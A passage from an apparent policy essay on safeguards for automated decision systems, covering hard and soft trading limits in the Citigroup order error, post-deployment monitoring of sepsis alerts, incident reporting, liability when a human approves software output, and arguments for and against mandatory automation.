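A British case shows why the limit must be more than a warning. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistyped the order and created a basket worth $444 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) distinguishes the software's hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from its soft blocks, which a trader can. The order set off 711 alerts, including 65 hard blocks. The alerts appeared in a single pop-up that showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss the soft ones without scrolling down to read the rest.

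The hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the basket and the other $189 billion went on to a trading algorithm, according to the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it. Two monitoring teams failed to raise the alarm. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts, and the other team, which was covering for absent colleagues, did not react to 284 alerts.

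The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although the New York desk did. The mistaken order was more than 7,000 times the size of the intended one, so even a loose limit of $1 billion, 17 times the intended size, would have stopped all of it. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

People still have to maintain these limits. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists common failings in its *Market Access Rule* guidance. Some firms set thresholds that are unreasonable for their business, and some raise a limit for the day without approval or any procedure for lowering it again. For soft blocks, FINRA recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately.

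A limit only stops errors that produce an extreme value in something the software can measure, and a single false Robodebt claim did not. A cap on the number of new debts each week might have stopped the scheme's sudden expansion, but the department wanted the expansion and would have raised the cap.

An organisation can also limit the type of action a system takes. California, for example, bars insurers' software from refusing care, which confines the software to decisions whose errors rarely hurt a patient. Such limits also suit AI agents. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that House Democrats have asked the SEC about agents that trade through retail brokers. A broker's hard blocks already apply to these agents' orders, as they do to orders placed by people.

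### Monitoring after a system is in use

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were far too many. No test before the pandemic could have predicted this. Monitoring catches such changes, as well as errors visible only across many cases.

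The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring system, and both providers and deployers to report serious incidents and correct the problem, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The provider will generally have 15 days from learning of an incident to report it to the authorities, 10 days if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. These duties will probably have little effect before the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

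These reports will miss many problems. The duty covers incidents that led to harm, so it excludes near misses like the pneumonia model's rule about asthma. People also won't report an incident if they don't connect it with the software. When a patient dies of sepsis that a model failed to flag, the death looks like any other death from sepsis. The Michigan researchers found 1,709 missed cases only because they compared the scores with the outcomes of every patient.

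That comparison is less reliable once staff act on the alerts. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as infected only if a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a test of body fluids. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct even if the patient was not infected. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced, which is some reassurance.

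Aviation collects near misses as well as accidents. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA, open to pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. NASA cannot punish anyone, so people have less reason to stay silent. EU law requires aviation staff to report certain occurrences within 72 hours and protects those who make honest mistakes.

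A benefits agency could copy much of this reporting system cheaply. With one in place, caseworkers who suspected that averaged income was producing false debts could have reported it outside the department. But voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, and they only help if someone acts on them. After the first 737 MAX crash in October 2018, airlines kept flying the aircraft until a second one crashed in March 2019.

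### Who pays when a person approved the output

Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm, even if no regulator is watching. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) argues that a human in the loop can weaken this incentive, because the developer can avoid liability by blaming the user's mistake. Developers can also use contracts to limit what they owe or shift the cost to customers. In Tschider's view, people "have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems". Tschider would shift liability to the people outside the loop, who design, test and govern the system.

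In the United States, how much people can recover for an injury they failed to prevent while supervising an automated system depends mostly on state law. Suppose a driver who is supposed to supervise self-driving software suffers a $500,000 injury, and a jury finds the driver 60 percent at fault for not intervening. The driver recovers $200,000 in a state that divides the loss by share of fault, but nothing in a state that bars claims by anyone mostly at fault. A minority of states bar the claim even if the driver was only 1 percent at fault.

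Courts also disagree about whether software on its own is a product, which affects whether an injured person must prove carelessness. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that another person was at fault.

Having a human supervisor does not fully protect a company from liability, however. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third at fault for a crash in which a driver using Autopilot looked down for his phone and the car killed a woman at the roadside. The jury assigned the other two-thirds of the fault to the driver and ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

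EU law will be clearer for physical injuries under the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If a defective program misses a tumour and a careless radiologist agrees with it, the patient can claim the full loss from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. The manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract. A court can also presume that the program was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

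The patient still has to show that the program was defective, though, and missing 5 percent of tumours does not necessarily make it so. If the only fault was the radiologist's, national negligence law applies. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

Liability can also backfire, because a hospital that expects lawsuits only when doctors override the software will push them towards over-reliance.

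### Keeping a decision out of software

The case for not automating is strongest where a prediction cannot be good enough. The California committee quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote that predicting people's social behaviour "is not a solvable technology problem". *Against Predictive Optimization*, which they co-wrote, describes a hypothetical state that replaces its minimum driving age with a computer's estimate of each teenager's accident risk. Families could no longer plan for when a child would be allowed to drive. Approved teenagers might think themselves safe and take more risks, and rejected teenagers could not appeal effectively without knowing why they were rejected.

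The alternative in that example is a fixed age, which involves no more human judgment than the model does. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that well-designed scoring formulas match machine learning on a range of tasks and are simple enough to work out by hand. Staff can keep using such a formula when the computers fail.

Human officials are slow, expensive and inconsistent, and the rules they apply are rarely tested either. Lobel (2024) builds on this point in *Automation Rights*, arguing that lawmakers judge AI's failures in absolute terms and rarely compare them with people's. A fair comparison would cover accuracy, access, how well each can be explained, how easily failures can be traced, the prospects for improvement, and liability. In Lobel's view, where AI performs better, people should have a right to demand it, organisations should have a duty to use it, and the law should sometimes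 prohibit human intervention.

Lobel is right up to a point, since an ordinary reviewer makes a very accurate system worse on average. The demand for comparison is also sound. A sepsis model that misses 40 percent of cases may be worth having if it detects the others hours before doctors do. When the new version caught a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician had recognised it, depending on the hospital.

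Lobel's examples are less convincing. Lobel cites a US government figure that human error accounts for 94 percent of serious crashes, but the agency that published it warns against treating the last failure before a crash as its cause. The figure also doesn't measure how many new crashes automated cars would cause. Lobel's main precedent is a rule that lets airliners fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. The rule requires automation, but the pilots stay in the cockpit and can disconnect the autopilot if they need to.

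Mandatory automation already exists in narrower forms. The EU has required automatic emergency braking in all new cars since July 2024, and a broker's hard block stops an order even if the trader wants to proceed. In both cases a person does the work and the software intervenes only to prevent serious harm. A duty to let software make the whole decision is a much larger step, because an error in a mandatory system would affect everyone, and there would be no unautomated hospital or agency left for comparison.

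### Effects on skill and dependence

Most of these safeguards target wrong outputs. They do less to help when staff can no longer do the work themselves or an organisation cannot run without the system.

| Safeguard | Lost skill | Operational dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before use | Unaffected, unless the test also covers staff working without the system | Can prevent it, if the organisation is still free to say no |
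| Automatic limits | Unaffected when the software does the work; preserved when a person does it and the limit is only a backstop | Unaffected, and a block that stops the process requires a fallback |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Revealed only if someone measures unaided performance | Revealed if outages count as incidents |
| Liability | Little effect, because the loss is gradual and hard to trace to one employer | Some effect where customers can sue over an outage |
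| Keeping the decision human | Preserved | Avoided for that decision |
| Mandatory automation | Made worse without separate practice | Made worse, because the law rules out the alternative |

Lobel does not discuss either problem. A duty to automate would need to come with practice requirements and something like the resilience tests that financial regulators demand. Having people make every decision would avoid both problems, but it would also allow all the errors that good software prevents.

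Some work could be automated the way emergency braking is, with the system stepping in only when needed, so that the driver still drives every day. A radiologist could read each scan alone before the software checks it for anything missed. The hospital would save less time than if the software read first, but its radiologists would keep practising, and in an outage it would lose only the second opinion rather than the whole service.
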